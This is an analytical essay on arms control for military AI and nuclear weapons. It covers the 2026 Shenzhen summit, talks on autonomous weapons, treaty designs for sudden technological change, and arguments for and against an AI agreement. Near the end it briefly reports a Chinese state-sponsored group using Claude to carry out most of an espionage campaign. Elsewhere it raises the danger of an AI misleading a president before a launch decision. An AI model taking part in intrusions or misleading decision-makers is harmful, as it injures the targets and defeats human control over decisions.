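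Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) reported that their negotiators had been working on limits for AI in nuclear command because Ukraine and the Korean Peninsula had largely fallen off the agenda. The resulting declaration, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. Its four points cover UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war. The last promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but sets no date.

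The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said the meeting could become a starting point, but that there was no basis for expecting formal two-way or three-way talks soon (Sputnik, *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启*, 2026). China has long resisted such talks because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The three countries have already been discussing nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010, in a forum called the P5 process, without tangible results on arms control.

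Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and to promise not to add warheads to existing missiles. Satellites could check much of the freeze, but not the promise about warheads.

The United States and China have gone further on AI. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on its risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The White House text uses "super intelligence" throughout, but this is only Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

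After the Shenzhen meetings, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). President Biden and Xi had affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers far more decisions, but neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

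In the terms of Canfil's experiment, "military decisions" is general and "involved" is vague. "Involved" could describe an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute or one who studies each target for an hour. A broader deal also looks unlikely for now, since the two leaders hold opposing positions (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

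### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without human control. The UN talks on them take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and works by consensus. In early September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In October, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution on the subject, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

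Secretary-General Guterres asked the Convention's review conference in November to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations. On 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. That was still the position in early December.

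Diplomats had a definition, a proposal and the support of most countries, but they lacked the consent of two military powers that want more freedom to develop the weapons. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, told the Associated Press that "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy", but slower technology would not have changed the two powers' position. The pace does affect the consequences of delay. Armed forces have used drones that attack independently in a few places but have not adopted them widely. If they adopt them widely before 2028, negotiators will be asking governments to give up weapons they already rely on.

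### Seven ways to design a treaty for surprise

| Design | What it does when a new weapon appears | Precedent | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| General prohibition | Covers the weapon immediately, because the ban is on a purpose | Chemical Weapons Convention | Scope |
| Standing consultative or scientific body | Gives the parties a place to examine the weapon and interpret the text | The commission that the United States and Soviet Union created in 1972 | Scope and verification |
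| Short term with scheduled revision | Lets the parties rebalance the deal at the next renewal | The five-year SALT I freeze | Bargain |
| Fast amendment of technical annexes | Updates lists and procedures without a new ratification | International rules on ship safety | Scope and verification |
| Limits on conduct or effects | Applies the same rules of behaviour to the new equipment | The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea | Scope |
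| Exchange of warning | Requires a party to tell the others about a test, accident or capability | The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents | Bargain, by correcting exaggerated fears |
| Agreement among willing states | Lets supporters act without the states that object | The 1997 landmine treaty | Deadlock, which leaves the other failures unrepaired |

Lawyers in Canfil's experiment tended to read broad treaty wording as covering a new satellite, but states can still violate a broad ban in secret, as the Soviet biological weapons program showed. Governments also have to agree that the purpose being banned is unacceptable. They agree about poison, but few want to renounce AI in weapons, so a general ban would probably have to cover something narrower, such as launching nuclear weapons without a human decision.

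Consultative bodies work when both sides attend. Within two years of its creation in 1972, the Standing Consultative Commission had settled procedures for dismantling old launchers. Russia's refusal to convene New START's commission, however, left the treaty's procedure for new weapons unusable. Scientific bodies depend less on good relations, because experts can publish a report even if governments are not negotiating. The OPCW's scientific advisers have published one on AI, though they can only recommend changes.

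The case for short terms depends on how reliably governments renew them. If treaty-breaking surprises come once every five years on average, a fixed ten-year treaty has a 14 percent chance of avoiding them all. A treaty with two-year terms would need four renewals to last as long. If the parties could tolerate any surprise until the next renewal and fix the treaty then, it would be more likely than the fixed treaty to last ten years as long as each renewal had more than about a 61 percent chance of success. Its chance of lasting ten years would be 66 percent if each renewal had a 90 percent chance, but only 6 percent if each had a 50 percent chance. When the SALT I freeze ran out in 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they would keep observing it while they negotiated a successor. In 2026, the United States and Russia could not agree to keep New START's limits for one more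 year.

Fast amendment procedures have worked well outside arms control. Many changes to ship safety rules take effect automatically unless enough governments object by a deadline. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a quick procedure, but speeding it up further would save limited time. New entries on its list of controlled chemicals took effect 27 months after the Salisbury attack, and only about six of those months were a fixed waiting period.

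A harder problem is that governments do not want experts to change their main obligations. New START's commission could alter technical annexes without a formal amendment only if the changes did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". A limit on the computation used to train AI would be such an obligation, but it would also need frequent revision. As a compromise, governments could approve a range in advance and let a technical body adjust the limit within it.

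Rules of conduct work best when the other side can see the conduct. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea bars commanders from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. The rule applies to any ship, however advanced, and the targeted crew can see a violation. A rule that humans must take part in military decisions is much harder to check, because those decisions are made inside a headquarters and outsiders can't see how much a person thought about an AI system's advice.

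Governments adopted the convention on nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Radioactive fallout crosses borders, so a state gains little by hiding an accident its neighbours will detect anyway. A discovery made in a data centre can stay hidden, so warning agreements are more promising for accidents and visible preparations, such as missile tests or very large training runs, than for discoveries. For example, a 1988 agreement obliges Washington and Moscow to announce long-range missile launches. When Russia suspended New START, it promised to keep following the 1988 agreement.

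The landmine treaty shows the speed and the limits of going ahead without unwilling states. After talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to produce a ban in 1996, Canada invited supporters to negotiate elsewhere, and governments signed a treaty in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave, citing the threat from Russia. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could take the same route, with 163 favorable votes to build on, but a country that borders a non-member with such weapons might find it hard to stay in the treaty.

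Only short treaty terms deal directly with a changed balance of power, and they depend on governments agreeing to each renewal. Most of the other designs repair treaty texts or procedures. Combining a general ban, an updatable list and a scientific body, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already does, would be a sensible protection against unforeseen inventions.

### Four proposals

Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of states and companies, which could mark military AI with distinct hardware, particular safety protocols or watermarks that outsiders can verify, according to the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Members would not have to limit AI itself. Companies might join because governments would pay more for products that met the standards, help with compliance costs, and exclude other companies from valuable markets.

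This could prevent some verification failures, but a watermark identifies only the systems whose owners want others to recognise them. A state planning a surprise could use an unmarked civilian model. The cartel would also need American and Chinese companies to cooperate, but Udinmwen notes that Washington was tightening restrictions on Chinese companies at the time of the Shenzhen meeting.

The "anticipatory arms control" initiative that Shaw and colleagues described in July 2026 would start earlier. Its organisers want governments, AI companies, security experts and researchers concerned with human survival to shape technology together, before early choices limit what is possible later. Canfil's history of bans on future weapons gives this some support, but it also suggests the main objection, which is that a state that overestimates its lead will see no reason to accept limits. Companies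 might help correct such overestimates, since they often know better than governments how close their competitors are.

Perry World House doubts that the superpower model of arms control can work for three nuclear peers, and has started a project to find smaller measures on AI and nuclear weapons that Beijing and different leaders in Washington might accept. It reasons that concern about AI has created some diplomatic momentum, while ordinary nuclear talks have stalled. Companies have also published some of their AI standards and testing practices, which an agreement could refer to more easily than the details of a secret weapons program.

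An obvious candidate is a formal promise never to let an algorithm decide on a nuclear launch. Perry World House says governments have found that scenario relatively easy to disavow but have not formally renounced it. Even this may be difficult, since Russia opposed language on AI in nuclear command at the NPT conference and the Shenzhen declaration omitted the subject. The promise would also not address subtler dangers, such as an AI system giving a president misleading information before a launch decision.

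Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy relies on American resilience and on countermeasures to AI-enabled weapons, so it does not need another country's agreement. It is not meant to win the AI race or slow it. It would not repair a treaty, but it could make technological surprise less frightening. However, a rival may not be able to tell the countermeasures from preparations for an attack, especially if the countermeasures include new weapons.

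### Could new weapons replace nuclear ones?

*Disarmament by Replacement* (Williams, 2026) argues that technological surprise could also make nuclear disarmament possible, if a new technology did the work of nuclear weapons better. States have often given up weapons they no longer needed, but almost never weapons they still valued. Williams distinguishes obsolescence, when a weapon no longer has much strategic use, from disarmament, the deliberate process of reducing reliance on it and getting rid of it. Obsolescence can come first and make disarmament easier. The historical examples include crossbows, cavalry, zeppelins, dreadnoughts and biological weapons.

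Nuclear weapons deter attacks, bring prestige and can destroy deeply buried targets. Williams thinks that advanced conventional weapons, synthetic biological agents or something an AI invents might take over some of these functions. This is partly a warning, because the replacements could be easier to use, less humane and further outside human control. Williams wants the United States to raise such technologies in the P5 process and to build closer relations with private companies.

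The biological example only partly supports the theory. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, when it already had a large nuclear arsenal, but the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and secretly expanded its biological program. States also keep old weapons alongside new ones, as both superpowers did when they kept nuclear bombers after building missiles that could do much of the same job. A replacement would have to arrive in several countries at about the same time, because if one state had it first, the others would probably keep their nuclear weapons as protection against it.

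### The case against any agreement

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that China would exploit an agreement on AI. Dodge and Hochberg expect American courts and institutions to enforce the rules at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese organisations could ignore them. They say China is also behind in leading AI models and the hardware to run them, so slowing everyone else down would help it catch up. Verification would be almost impossible, in their view, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and to deny China chips, manufacturing tools, software and talent.

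Several treaty histories support them. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale and built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that breached the ABM Treaty, and the United States says Russia violated the INF Treaty. Open and closed societies also differ, since journalists, courts and employees are more likely to expose cheating in Washington than in Beijing.

Their evidence about China is less direct, because it concerns trade agreements, smuggled chips and cyber-espionage. Their examples of broken arms treaties come from Germany, the Soviet Union and Russia. In one case, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, and about four of the intrusions succeeded. This shows that China will use AI aggressively, but no arms control agreement prohibited the campaign. US officials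 have raised doubts about China's compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, but the treaty has no inspectors who could settle the question.

Soviet behaviour was also more mixed than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet, and inspectors checked the destruction. The contrast with the biological program suggests that Moscow's compliance depended heavily on whether anyone could catch it cheating.

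The claim that limits would help China catch up assumes that China would cheat, since a limit on development that both countries obeyed would tend to preserve the American lead. Their objection to verification is also hard to reconcile with their own remedy. They write that chips, talent and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", yet they want strict export controls on many of the same things and think good enforcement could preserve the advantage for up to ten years. Effective controls would require close tracking of chips, which could also help verify a treaty. Export controls do have the advantage that the United States and its allies can impose them without China's consent.

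Dodge and Hochberg do not weigh the risk that denial could provoke a preventive war. In the two-period model of preventive war, a state becomes more likely to attack as it expects to lose more by waiting. A public plan to race ahead and hold China back would give Beijing reason to expect a greater loss from waiting.

Their argument is most persuasive against a ban on AI research, which a state could break in secret for a large reward. It is much weaker against the US-China channel for reporting AI incidents. China could lie on it or ignore it, but would gain little that it could not gain without one.
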